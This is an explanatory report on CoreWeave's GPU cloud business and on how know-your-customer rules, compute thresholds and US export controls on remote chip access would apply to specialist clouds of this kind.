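# CoreWeave and what it means for AI compute governance and forecasting

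## CoreWeave's business and what it discloses

CoreWeave is an American cloud computing company that rents out Nvidia processors in bulk, mainly to businesses that build or run artificial intelligence. It operates the processors in data centers and usually rents them under contracts that last several years. Its customers include Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, so some of the work behind the best-known AI models runs on hardware that their developers do not own. People who want to oversee AI care about CoreWeave because it is separate from the labs, knows how many chips each customer rents, and could cut off access to them. Forecasters care about it because it is listed on the Nasdaq exchange and has to publish accounts. It also reports its electrical capacity and signed orders every quarter, and outsiders can use these figures to try to estimate how much computing the labs are buying.

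CoreWeave's founders started the business in 2017 to mine cryptocurrency with graphics processors, and later began renting out the same kind of chip. The company went public in March 2025, selling 37 million shares at $40 each, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the report it filed with American regulators for the first quarter of 2026. Wheatley (2026) reported in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.66 billion, up 168% from a year earlier, with a net loss of $709 million.

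### Clusters, clouds and compute governance

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that performs many simple calculations at the same time, which suits the arithmetic inside a neural network. One GPU is far too slow to train a large model, so developers spread the job over thousands. Each chip handles its share of the data or of the model and exchanges results with the others. A GPU cluster is a group of these chips together with the servers, storage and fast network that let them work as one machine. The network needs to be fast because chips sit idle while they wait for each other's results. Nvidia now sells some of its hardware in cluster-sized units, such as the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs. CoreWeave (2026) reported being the first company to bring up and validate this system. The same cluster can be used for training or for inference, which means running a finished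 model for its users.

CoreWeave is a specialist GPU cloud, which the industry calls a "neocloud". Its main business is renting out AI processors, and a few customers provide most of its revenue. Most companies that rent computing power use a hyperscaler, a very large general-purpose cloud such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Hyperscalers offer AI chips alongside databases, storage, office software and many other products, and they serve a huge number of customers. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, points out that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon can fund data centers with cash from their other businesses, while a neocloud needs outside funding.

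The two kinds of company overlap in practice. Microsoft, a hyperscaler, is CoreWeave's largest customer. CoreWeave also sells a private fiber link from its data centers to other clouds, beginning with Google's, so that customers can split their work between them. It has also moved partly into software. In May 2025 it paid about $1 billion for Weights & Biases, which makes tools that developers use while training models.

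In AI policy, compute means the processing power used to train and run AI models, measured in operations or chip-hours. Compute governance means overseeing AI development by tracking or controlling access to the chips it needs. The idea appeals to policymakers because chips are easier to control than software or ideas. Only a few companies make the advanced ones, governments can count them and stop them at a border, and a large cluster needs a building and a power supply that are hard to hide. Cloud companies complicate this by renting out remote access, which lets a developer use chips over a network without owning or importing them. Some proposals would therefore require cloud companies to verify who their customers are, as banks do under know-your-customer rules. Many of these proposals were written with Amazon, Microsoft and Google in mind, and CoreWeave is structured rather differently.

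### Who owns what in one cluster

Each CoreWeave cluster depends on several companies, including Nvidia, which supplies the GPUs and owns part of CoreWeave. Nvidia bought $2 billion of new shares in January 2026, and CoreWeave's accounts for that quarter show a private placement of 23 million shares that raised just under $2 billion after costs. In September 2025, Nvidia had also agreed to buy capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to anyone else, under an order with an initial value of $6.3 billion that runs to April 2032. Nvidia may soon provide more of CoreWeave's funding. Wheatley reported that CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts that most of the capital for 2027 would come from customers' prepayments and from hardware partners such as Nvidia.

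CoreWeave often rents its buildings from data-center developers, and where it does own part of a property, its share can be small. In June 2025 it formed a joint venture with a developer to build a campus in New Jersey. The developer took 85% and CoreWeave took 15%, which had grown to 20% by March 2026. CoreWeave manages the construction and the property, and will rent the finished campus from the venture for 15 years at a rent tied to the cost of construction. It is also building its own facility in Pennsylvania to depend less on such landlords, according to Parameter, a stock-market news site.

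Lenders finance much of CoreWeave's hardware. The computing equipment itself secures some of the loans, including one for $3.1 billion that CoreWeave announced in 2026. Customers also help finance the hardware by paying in advance. At the end of March 2026, the company held $7.5 billion for services it had not yet delivered. CoreWeave installs and operates the clusters, and customers use them under contracts signed in advance. These committed contracts brought in 98% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and on-demand rental brought in very little.

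Knowledge of the cluster is probably split the same way. A landlord can see how much electricity the tenant draws, and a lender can read the contract that secures the loan. CoreWeave knows which chips it has assigned to which account. The customer of record, which is the company that signed the contract, or another company it is acting for, knows best what the chips are computing.

### Customers and contracts

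Microsoft has been CoreWeave's largest customer, providing 62% of revenue in 2024, according to CoreWeave's share prospectus, and about two-thirds in 2025. Microsoft also runs an enormous cloud of its own, so it can use the capacity it rents for its own products or pass it on to its own customers. Its share of revenue therefore doesn't show who ultimately uses the compute.

OpenAI signed three agreements with CoreWeave in 2025. In March it committed to pay up to $11.9 billion through October 2030. A second agreement in May added up to $4 billion through April 2029, and a third in September added up to $6.5 billion, bringing the total to as much as $22.4 billion. OpenAI also became a shareholder with the March contract, when CoreWeave issued it $350 million of stock.

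Meta, the owner of Facebook, followed in September 2025 with a six-year contract worth up to $14.2 billion. The value comes from Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Expands AI Cloud Infrastructure to 2.9 GW, Triples Revenue*, and the term from Parameter. A further agreement in April 2026 was worth $21 billion. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, became a customer in 2026.

CoreWeave's other customers are more varied. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, it named the machinery maker Caterpillar, the writing-software company Grammarly and the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs as customers, and reported more business from the coding company Cognition and the trading firm Hudson River Trading. Jane Street, another trading firm, invested $1 billion in CoreWeave after expanding its contract. Like Nvidia and OpenAI, it now has more than one financial relationship with CoreWeave.

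A contract value given as "up to" an amount is a maximum, and CoreWeave earns the money only as it delivers the capacity. The published values also cover only part of its business. The OpenAI and Meta agreements total at most $57.6 billion, and CoreWeave has already delivered some of that capacity. Its outstanding orders in September 2026 were about $132.5 billion, so at least about $75 billion came from other contracts.

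### Power and backlog

CoreWeave describes its size mainly through two measures of electrical power and two of money. Active power is the electrical capacity running and available for customers. Contracted power is all the capacity the company has secured, including capacity at sites that developers have not yet finished or connected. CoreWeave reports both in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts).

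Remaining performance obligations measure the price of what customers have committed to buy but CoreWeave has not yet delivered. The company subtracts an estimate of the sums it may never collect, such as credits to customers for outages, revenue lost to late delivery, and capacity it has the right to resell. At the end of March 2026 the figure was $98.8 billion. CoreWeave expected to earn 36% of it within two years, another 39% in the two years after that, and the rest over the following three years, into 2033.

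CoreWeave defines revenue backlog as remaining performance obligations "plus other amounts we estimate will be recognized as revenue" under committed contracts, provided the company meets its delivery and availability requirements. In the autumn of 2025 CoreWeave (2025) told analysts that it had over $55 billion of backlog and $50 billion of remaining performance obligations, a difference of at least $5 billion. By March 2026 the difference had shrunk to $0.6 billion, while the backlog was $99.4 billion (杨, *CoreWeave大涨！Q2营收翻倍超预期，积压订单达1040亿美元*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn).

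Gerut (2025), writing in *Fortune*, reports CoreWeave's backlog for June 2025. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) reports the same backlog for September 2026 as Global Data Center Hub does.

| End of | Active power | Contracted power | Revenue backlog | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about 0.36 GW | about 1.3 GW | $15.1 billion (remaining performance obligations) | CoreWeave's prospectus |
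| June 2025 | about 0.47 GW | 2.2 GW | about $30 billion | CoreWeave, Parameter, Gerut |
| September 2025 | about 0.59 GW | 2.9 GW | $55.6 billion | Converge Digest |
| December 2025 | over 0.85 GW | about 3.1 GW | $66.8 billion | CoreWeave's year-end results |
| June 2026 | 1.5 GW | about 3.7 GW | about $104 billion | CoreWeave |
| September 2026 | over 1.7 GW | over 4.6 GW | about $132.5 billion | Global Data Center Hub, EconoTimes |

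Backlog grew almost ninefold in these 21 months, while active power grew a little less than fivefold. This gap is expected because CoreWeave signs contracts years before delivery, but it means that backlog greatly overstates how much computing exists today. Active power is a better measure of current capacity. Even in September 2026, it was only about 37% of contracted power, and more than 1.3 GW of the contracted total was outside the United States. CoreWeave expected to have a little over 1.85 GW active by the end of the year.

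Contracted power can include capacity that no customer has rented. In autumn 2025, CoreWeave said that more than 1 GW of its 2.9 GW of contracted power was still available to sell. Dividing the backlog by all 2.9 GW would therefore have understated the contract value per gigawatt of rented capacity.

Revenue can also be a misleading guide to computing capacity, at least over short periods. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, revenue rose by 42%, while active power at the end of the quarter rose by only about 13%. Part of the difference is due to timing, because nearly 500 MW came into service during the second quarter and brought in a full quarter's revenue only in the third. Average running power therefore probably rose by closer to 28%. Higher prices explain much of the rest. According to Global Data Center Hub, management said that prices rose by about 25% across its products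 in July and by another 10% later in the quarter, so a dollar of revenue represented less computing in September than in June.

None of the four measures separates training from inference, or gives the number and model of the chips.

### Customers known only by letter

CoreWeave discloses much less about its customers in its regular financial reports than in its press releases. In its quarterly reports, it gives the revenue share of any customer that accounts for 10% or more, but identifies the customer only by a letter. Customer A provided 45% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and Customer B provided 20%. According to a note beneath the table, the letters "may represent different customers than those reported in a previous period."

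An outsider can still identify some of the customers. The same table attributes 72% of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to Customer A, which is almost certainly Microsoft, based on the figures for 2024 and 2025. Both of Customer A's percentages come from the same row of the same report, so they can safely be compared. They imply that Microsoft's spending rose from about $707 million to about $935 million even as its share of revenue fell. Customer B is harder to identify because OpenAI and Meta both have large enough contracts. Comparing Customer B across successive reports is riskier still, because the label could refer to a different company in each report without any sign of the change.

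Customer C accounted for less than 10% of CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, or under $208 million, but it owed 22% of the money due to CoreWeave at the end of March, or roughly $466 million. Because Customer C owed more than twice what it had bought that quarter, CoreWeave most likely billed it for capacity not yet delivered, and CoreWeave does invoice some customers in advance. Customer C therefore appears to be in the early stages of a large contract, though late payment could also explain the balance.

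Other names can be found by comparing documents. The quarterly report mentions an unnamed "strategic customer" that received 9 million shares worth $350 million in March 2025, and the prospectus had already identified the recipient as OpenAI. This works only where CoreWeave has published the name elsewhere, which it does not always do. In the autumn of 2025, for example, it announced another contract with an unnamed hyperscaler.

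Customers that account for less than 10% of both revenue and unpaid bills do not appear in the table, and the dollar amount needed to reach 10% rises as CoreWeave grows. In the first quarter of 2025, a customer could spend up to $98 million without reaching 10% of revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, that limit was about $366 million. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, that would pay for about 55,000 GPUs running continuously all quarter.

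## Identifying who uses a rented GPU cluster

CoreWeave's accounts identify only a few of its customers. A government that wanted to know more could require the company to verify its customers' identities and report some of them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how such a requirement might work, based on the rules for American banks, which must find out who ultimately owns a corporate customer and report suspicious activity to the government.

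### The know-your-customer proposal

The scheme begins with a threshold, measured in total operations. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting it at the amount used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, which would have covered only a handful of projects. A cloud company can apply this threshold without looking at a customer's work. It bills by the chip-hour and knows which chips it has supplied, so it can calculate the number of operations from the bill. The government would review the threshold regularly, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute.

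A customer that expects to cross the threshold goes through identity checks first. The provider collects the company's registration details and the names of its directors and beneficial owners (the people who control it or own at least 25% of it). The provider checks these against government registries and asks what the compute is for. It then monitors usage, and asks again if a customer that planned to run a finished model appears to be training one. For customers that don't know in advance how much compute they will need, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reaches the threshold without having passed the checks loses access.

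The provider keeps records of the customers it supplied and those it refused. It reports a customer to the government only if the customer fits a "high-risk" profile the government has defined. Examples include companies on the Entity List (the US list of foreign organizations subject to special export restrictions), companies whose funding is unclear, and companies that ask for far more compute than the leading models need. The government could then order the provider to pause or end the service.

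### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) expanded this idea into four roles for compute providers. As a securer, the provider protects the building, the hardware and the network so that thieves cannot steal a customer's model. As a record keeper, it logs who used which chips and for how long. As a verifier, it checks whether customers are who they claim to be and are using the chips as they declared. As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off a customer that breaks the rules.

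Providers can fill some of these roles much more easily than others. They already keep detailed records and can shut down an account at any time. Their security is probably good enough against opportunistic criminals but inadequate against hackers backed by a government. How well they can verify information depends on what kind it is. The table follows an assessment by Heim and colleagues, based on interviews and the privacy policies of several providers, including CoreWeave.

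| Information | What it can show | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details, such as name, payment data and internet addresses | Who holds the account | Customers can fake much of it |
| Billing data: chips requested and hours used | The most operations a customer could have run | Very hard to falsify |
| Cluster data, such as power use and traffic between servers | Whether the work resembles training or inference | Customers can disguise it, probably at a cost in efficiency |
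| Server data, such as how busy each chip is | A closer estimate of the operations performed | Only some providers collect it, and customers can disguise it |
| Code, training data and model settings | Which model the customer is training or running, and on what data | Providers normally cannot inspect it |

Billing data therefore gives only an upper limit on the size of a customer's largest training run. A customer with enough chip-hours for one very large run may have used them for ten smaller runs, or for inference. To tell these apart, the provider needs the cluster and server data. Large training runs tend to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Researchers have trained software to recognize different kinds of AI work from such signals, and one system reached 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But the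 researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves, in more controlled conditions than those of a commercial cluster. Heim and colleagues point out that a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

CoreWeave may know more about some customers than a typical provider does, because developers can log their training runs with its Weights & Biases software. Intrator said in CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that the platform had tracked over a billion runs. These logs could help verify a customer's account of its work, but customers can choose other tools and would probably object to their data being used this way.

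Both papers were written with larger companies in mind. Egan and Heim gave Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle as examples of providers the scheme would affect, and Heim and colleagues wrote that the most advanced AI research is done at hyperscalers or with them. Their general definition of a compute provider, a firm that makes computing resources available for AI, clearly covers CoreWeave. But a footnote narrows the focus to entities that "own and operate data centers", which fits CoreWeave poorly because it rents many of its buildings. A law would work better if it put the duty on whoever controls access to the chips.

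### The legal position

The United States came close to adopting part of this scheme. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told companies to report the existence and location of any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, which takes roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It also called for cloud companies to report foreign customers that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out this second part of the order. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including small ones.

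The government would have learned little from the rule about CoreWeave's main customers. Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic are all American, and under the order American developers reported their own large training runs. The rule would have applied to some of CoreWeave's other customers, such as the Canadian company Cohere and the French company Mistral, both named in CoreWeave's filing for its stock market listing (Fortune, 2025). Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to domestic customers, so that the government could compare a developer's report with its provider's records.

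President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, before the Commerce Department issued a final rule. The proposed rule was also based on an order Trump signed in January 2021 to combat foreign hacking, and that order remained in place. The department therefore kept a legal basis for checking foreign customers' identities, but lost the instruction to collect reports on their training runs.

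California considered a broader duty in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, which would have required operators of large clusters to identify any customer buying enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and regulates developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act also regulates developers, with extra duties that generally begin at 10^25 operations. Neither law requires cluster operators to identify their customers, but a November 2026 US rule on remote access by Chinese companies gives them a separate reason to do so.

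### Customers that are clouds themselves

Identity checks are least informative when the customer is another cloud company. Microsoft would easily pass any check, but CoreWeave wouldn't know whether the chips were running Microsoft's own work or that of a Microsoft customer, such as OpenAI. Runtime's *So you wanna be an AI cloud provider* describes Microsoft as relying on CoreWeave for excess capacity, which suggests that a Microsoft customer could use Microsoft's own chips one month and CoreWeave's the next.

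Google may have a similar arrangement. According to Reuters' *CoreWeave to offer compute capacity in Google's new cloud deal with OpenAI* (2025), which relies on unnamed sources, CoreWeave was to supply computing capacity to Google's cloud business, which would supply it to OpenAI. OpenAI also rents from CoreWeave directly, so if the report is right, CoreWeave could record some of OpenAI's use under OpenAI's name and the rest under Google's. Its records would understate how much OpenAI was using, even though it had identified both customers correctly.

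The evidence in these cases is split between two companies. CoreWeave has the hardware data, which could show that a large training run is under way, while Microsoft or Google knows the customer's name. Egan and Heim briefly anticipated this in their list of checks, asking providers to investigate companies that sublet the compute "where relevant", but they did not explain how far down the chain a provider should look. One solution would be to require the company that deals with the final user to verify that user's identity and pass the result to whoever runs the chips. This would work reasonably well for Microsoft and Google, which are large, well known and subject to American law. It would be harder to enforce against a small foreign reseller.

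### One training run at three providers

A lab that buys from several providers creates a different problem, because no single provider sees its total compute use. If a lab buys 4×10^25 operations from each of three providers for one training run, the run uses 1.2×10^26 operations and exceeds a 10^26 threshold by 20%. Each provider sees operations equal to only 40% of the threshold, too little to trigger even the warning at 50%.

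The lab would probably use the three clusters one after another. Chips that train a large model together normally need to be in the same place, but a lab can save a partly trained model, copy it to another cluster and continue training there. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100 chips running for 90 days. At that rate, a lab with 60,000 chips at each provider would spend 36 days on each cluster and finish in 108 days.

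Providers could catch this by tracking how fast a customer computes as well as the total, as Heim and colleagues recommend. A customer with 60,000 H100 chips could pass 10^26 operations within 90 days, so a provider could flag it on the first day. The lab could rent 24,000 chips from each provider to avoid attention, but its training run would then take 270 days, a delay few labs would accept in a competitive market.

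Heim and colleagues also argue that splitting becomes impractical as models grow. Each new generation has usually needed about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is slightly above what current models use, a developer would have to split a next-generation run among more than ten providers to stay below it at each one, and few companies can supply clusters of that size. This is a good argument about a run of 10^27 operations, but it doesn't help with a run of 1.2×10^26. It also depends on developers continuing to use ten times as much compute for each generation.

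Labs also have ordinary reasons to use several providers. When OpenAI signed its first contract with CoreWeave, it already had arrangements with Microsoft and Oracle and a joint venture with SoftBank, according to Capacity's *CoreWeave inks $12bn deal with OpenAI*. It then added Google, in a deal that Reuters' *OpenAI to tap Google in unprecedented cloud service deal despite AI rivalry* presents as a way to depend less on Microsoft. There is no sign that OpenAI was trying to hide anything, but a regulator checking its total compute would need records from all of these companies.

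Egan and Heim propose that providers share information to catch customers who split their orders. Competitors who exchange customer data may break antitrust law, so they recommend official guidance on what is allowed. They also suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. In the three-provider example, every order is below the threshold, so providers would have to share records of customers well below it. That would make the scheme less narrow, and so less attractive.

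### Software for other companies' data centers

CoreWeave also runs clusters that belong to other companies. In March it launched Omni, a service in which the customer owns the building and hardware, and CoreWeave installs its cloud software and manages daily operations (CoreWeave, 2026). Intrator told analysts in August that CoreWeave had recently signed its first Omni deal, which would begin to grow in 2027. He described interest from governments, businesses and other cloud companies.

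It is unclear which company would be the compute provider in such a cluster, because CoreWeave operates the cloud in a data center that another company owns. CoreWeave supplies the software that assigns work to the chips, along with the networking, storage and monitoring, so it would probably have most of the technical information that a verifier needs. If the owner rents the cluster out, it would probably sign the contracts and know the users' names. Either company might be able to cut off a user, and each could assume that the other was doing the checks. A rule could make both responsible until they tell the regulator which of them will do the checks.

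Egan and Heim suggested that the scheme might later cover hardware suppliers and companies that use their own chips, which could include cases like Omni. Omni is a small part of CoreWeave's business, with only one deal signed by August 2026. It would matter more if governments or foreign cloud companies used it to build large clusters outside the United States.

### Surveys of where compute is

Regulators also need to know which clusters exist, and the available surveys can miss companies like CoreWeave. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins) mapped where cloud companies offered GPUs in October 2023. It covered Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, but not CoreWeave. These six companies had 187 cloud regions (groups of linked data centers around a city), of which 101 offered GPUs. Only nine regions offered the H100, then the most powerful chip for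 training, and eight of those were in the United States.

The survey covers these companies because together they held most of the public cloud market. That is sensible for studying general cloud services, but it leaves out CoreWeave, which rents large clusters to a few AI developers, so none of its campuses are counted. The survey also counts regions rather than chips, so a region with a few old GPUs counts as much as one with thousands of new ones.

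Including CoreWeave in the survey would probably have strengthened the finding that advanced chips are concentrated in the United States, where CoreWeave has most of its capacity. Including it could change the results for other countries. The survey found two cloud regions with GPUs in Indonesia, both offering only the V100, a chip from 2017. In August 2026, CoreWeave announced that it had contracted 360 MW of power in Indonesia, which would start to come into service in about 18 months. A new survey of the same six providers would miss this site, which could become one of the largest AI clusters in the country.

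### Privacy and cost

Cloud customers pay for confidentiality as well as chips, and an AI lab's code and data are among its most valuable property. Foreign customers may also worry that an American provider will pass information about them to its government. Both papers respond that a provider can apply the threshold using billing data it already has. Heim and colleagues add that most customers at this scale are companies, which have weaker privacy rights than individuals, and that providers could report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. These arguments are convincing for a count of chip-hours, but weaker for the cluster and server data that would distinguish training from inference, because those data can reveal something about how a lab works.

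Banking also shows that compliance can be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022. They expect a compute scheme to be far cheaper because it would cover few customers at few providers. That saving depends on keeping the scheme small. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal covered every foreign customer, and critics argued that it would harm privacy and make American cloud companies less competitive while doing little to stop hackers. Microsoft can also absorb compliance costs more easily than a new company can, so a badly designed rule could strengthen the hyperscalers.

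### CoreWeave and smaller clouds

Despite these difficulties, CoreWeave is in some ways easy to oversee. Committed contracts provide nearly all of its revenue, and CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave’s S-1* gives their typical length as two to five years. Two customers accounted for 77% of revenue in 2024, according to Runtime. Egan and Heim note that customers usually have to negotiate orders of this size with a sales team, so the provider knows about them well before the work starts. CoreWeave is also a publicly traded American company that a regulator can inspect and fine. The threat of a fine can improve compliance. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports rose sharply.

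CoreWeave's customers are becoming more varied. The company has begun to offer two- or three-year contracts to ordinary businesses, and it sells managed inference, in which it runs models for customers. In August it expected managed inference to be earning at least $250 million a year by the end of 2026, only a little over 1% of the annual rate of revenue it expected for the whole company. These customers are also unlikely to be training frontier models, and CoreWeave should often know which model it is running for them.

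Customers who are trying to hide are probably harder to identify at smaller and unlisted GPU clouds. A company with a few thousand chips cannot host a training run of 10^26 operations in a reasonable time, so a scheme with that threshold would mostly miss it. It could still host part of a divided run, or smaller projects for a buyer that cannot legally obtain the chips. One expert told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that if smuggled GPUs were reaching China, they were probably going into private clusters, because a public cloud that used them openly would risk its business with Nvidia. This was informed speculation, but the same incentive would apply to a small cloud elsewhere that had little to lose. To find such companies, a government would have to track the chips, for example through the registry of chip sales and transfers that Heim and colleagues suggest as a check on providers.

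## Applying chip export controls to specialist clouds

The United States designed its chip export controls for hardware that crosses a border. Since October 2022, it has required a license to export the most powerful AI chips to China. A rented chip stays in its data center while the customer sends code and data over a network and gets results back, so a Chinese company could rent an Nvidia processor in Malaysia that it could not legally buy.

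The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, concluded in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover computing capacity provided through a cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS changed its position only in November 2026, when it began to require licenses for some data centers that serve Chinese companies.

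### Shipped chips and rented chips

In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a response to a BIS request for advice on whether to restrict cloud access, Heim and Egan (2023) compared rented and shipped chips on four points and argued that rented chips are easier to control.

| What a government may want to control | Shipped chip | Rented access |
|---|---|---|
| Which country gets it | Controls the first destination, but not later resale | The provider can refuse customers from a country if it checks who they are |
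| Who uses it | Checks only at the first sale | The provider can keep checking the customer's identity |
| What it is for | No control after the sale | The provider can see how much compute a customer uses, which indicates the scale of the project |
| Whether use continues | No way to stop it | The provider can limit or end access at any time |

Heim and Egan concluded that the government should use this precision instead of banning all Chinese customers. They recommended stopping American clouds from supplying more than 10^26 operations to companies on the Entity List, while allowing other Chinese companies to rent. They argued that a blanket ban would cost American clouds business, encourage China to develop its own chips, and send customers to countries with fewer rules. They also wanted cloud companies to report every six months how much compute they had sold to each region, so that officials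 would notice a sudden rise. If models turned out to be dangerous, the government could quickly tighten the rules.

This argument is strong for future use, because a provider can end a customer's access in minutes. But if the government waits to act, the customer keeps any model it has already trained. The argument also depends on the provider obeying American regulators. CoreWeave would have to obey an order to cut off a customer, but a foreign company that owns Nvidia servers might ignore one. The United States would then have to threaten the company's future chip supply.

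### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader set of controls, the AI Diffusion Rule. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule required a license to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, as well as the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exceptions divided the world into three groups. Companies from the United States and 18 close allies, including Spain, could buy chips fairly freely for use in those countries. China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained almost entirely cut off. Most other countries, including India and Indonesia, could each import chips equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s through 2027. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per company each year, did not count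 toward this limit.

Cloud companies could avoid the national limits by becoming trusted operators, which the rule called "validated end users". An American company with worldwide status could build data centers in the middle group of countries without a license for each shipment, provided it met strict security standards. It had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and at least 75% in the United States and allied countries combined, with no more than 7% in any other single country.

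CoreWeave could have applied for this status, because eligibility depended on where a company was headquartered, not on its size. The percentage limits would still have favored hyperscalers. Seven percent of CoreWeave's 4.6 GW of contracted power is about 320 MW, so its planned 360 MW site in Indonesia would have been slightly too large. For a company with twice CoreWeave's capacity, the same site would have been well under the limit. This comparison is rough because the rule counted chip performance rather than electricity, but a smaller cloud would generally have reached the limit with fewer sites. Security standards also have fixed costs, which a large company can spread over more customers.

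The rule never took full effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

On the same day, BIS issued guidance that dealt more directly with rented chips. It warned that a company might need a license to supply chips to a cloud provider if the company knew that the provider would use them to train models for Chinese companies, and that those models would support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. It also listed warning signs that a buyer might be diverting chips. The guidance did not prohibit ordinary commercial rentals to Chinese companies. A cloud company also had little chance of knowing that a customer's model would have a military use, since it normally cannot inspect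 a customer's code or data.

In January 2026, BIS began to consider licenses for direct sales of some chips to China, such as Nvidia's H200. The conditions in the Federal Register limited shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the amount sold for use in the United States. They also required the Chinese buyer to check its customers' identities, to prevent prohibited organizations from using the chips remotely.

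### Remote-access bills

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would change export law to let BIS require licenses for the remote use of controlled chips, as it can for their export. The House of Representatives passed a version in September 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. The House passed another version by a large majority in January 2026. The bill would leave BIS to decide which customers need a license.

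BIS then acted under its existing powers in November 2026. Congress may still add to the new rule. The Washington Sun reported on December 3 that lawmakers were considering stricter chip controls in the annual defense bill and were seeking President Trump's approval.

### The November 2026 rule

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It regulates remote access to chips by restricting which data centers can receive them. A company needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips abroad if it has "knowledge" that they will go to a data center that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by avoiding obvious questions.

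The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also applies after delivery. If an overseas data center later starts serving these customers, its owner, operator or another party making the transfer must obtain a license. Data centers that served them before the rule have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS decides each application individually.

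The threshold for significance is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, as do about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. This is a very small cluster by the standards of frontier AI. Heim and Egan calculated that 48,000 H100s would need about 60 days to perform 10^26 operations, so 760 would need more than ten years. The threshold is based on capacity, which makes it easier to apply than one based on total use, because CoreWeave knows how many chips a contract includes before the customer starts work.

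The limit applies to a single data center or a group of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A cloud company therefore cannot avoid the rule by placing 400 H100s in each of two linked buildings. It is less clear when two distant sites running the same cloud software count as linked. Morrison Foerster advises companies to raise this in their comments to BIS, due by January 19, 2027.

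Under the rule, a customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company is therefore covered even if it signs the contract in Singapore and pays from a local bank. The rule also expects data centers and chip exporters to investigate "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people or companies from the listed countries. A minority Chinese shareholder would therefore deserve investigation, but would not by itself make a Singaporean company Chinese. A company that its Chinese founders moved to Singapore may also not count as Chinese if it has no Chinese parent.

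An operator has to trace each large customer's ownership, find out whether the customer passes capacity on to others, and add up the computing power that reaches covered companies. It has to repeat these checks when a customer's ownership or business changes. It may also need to know what the chips are used for, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or posts for a social network. A Chinese company could claim this exemption while using the chips to train a language model, and the operator might struggle to disprove the claim.

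The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Chips for companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

### A CoreWeave site in the United States

The rule would change very little for a CoreWeave campus in Texas rented to an American lab such as OpenAI. CoreWeave needs no license there because the customer isn't Chinese and CoreWeave doesn't export the chips or transfer them within a foreign country. The same is true of most of CoreWeave's current business.

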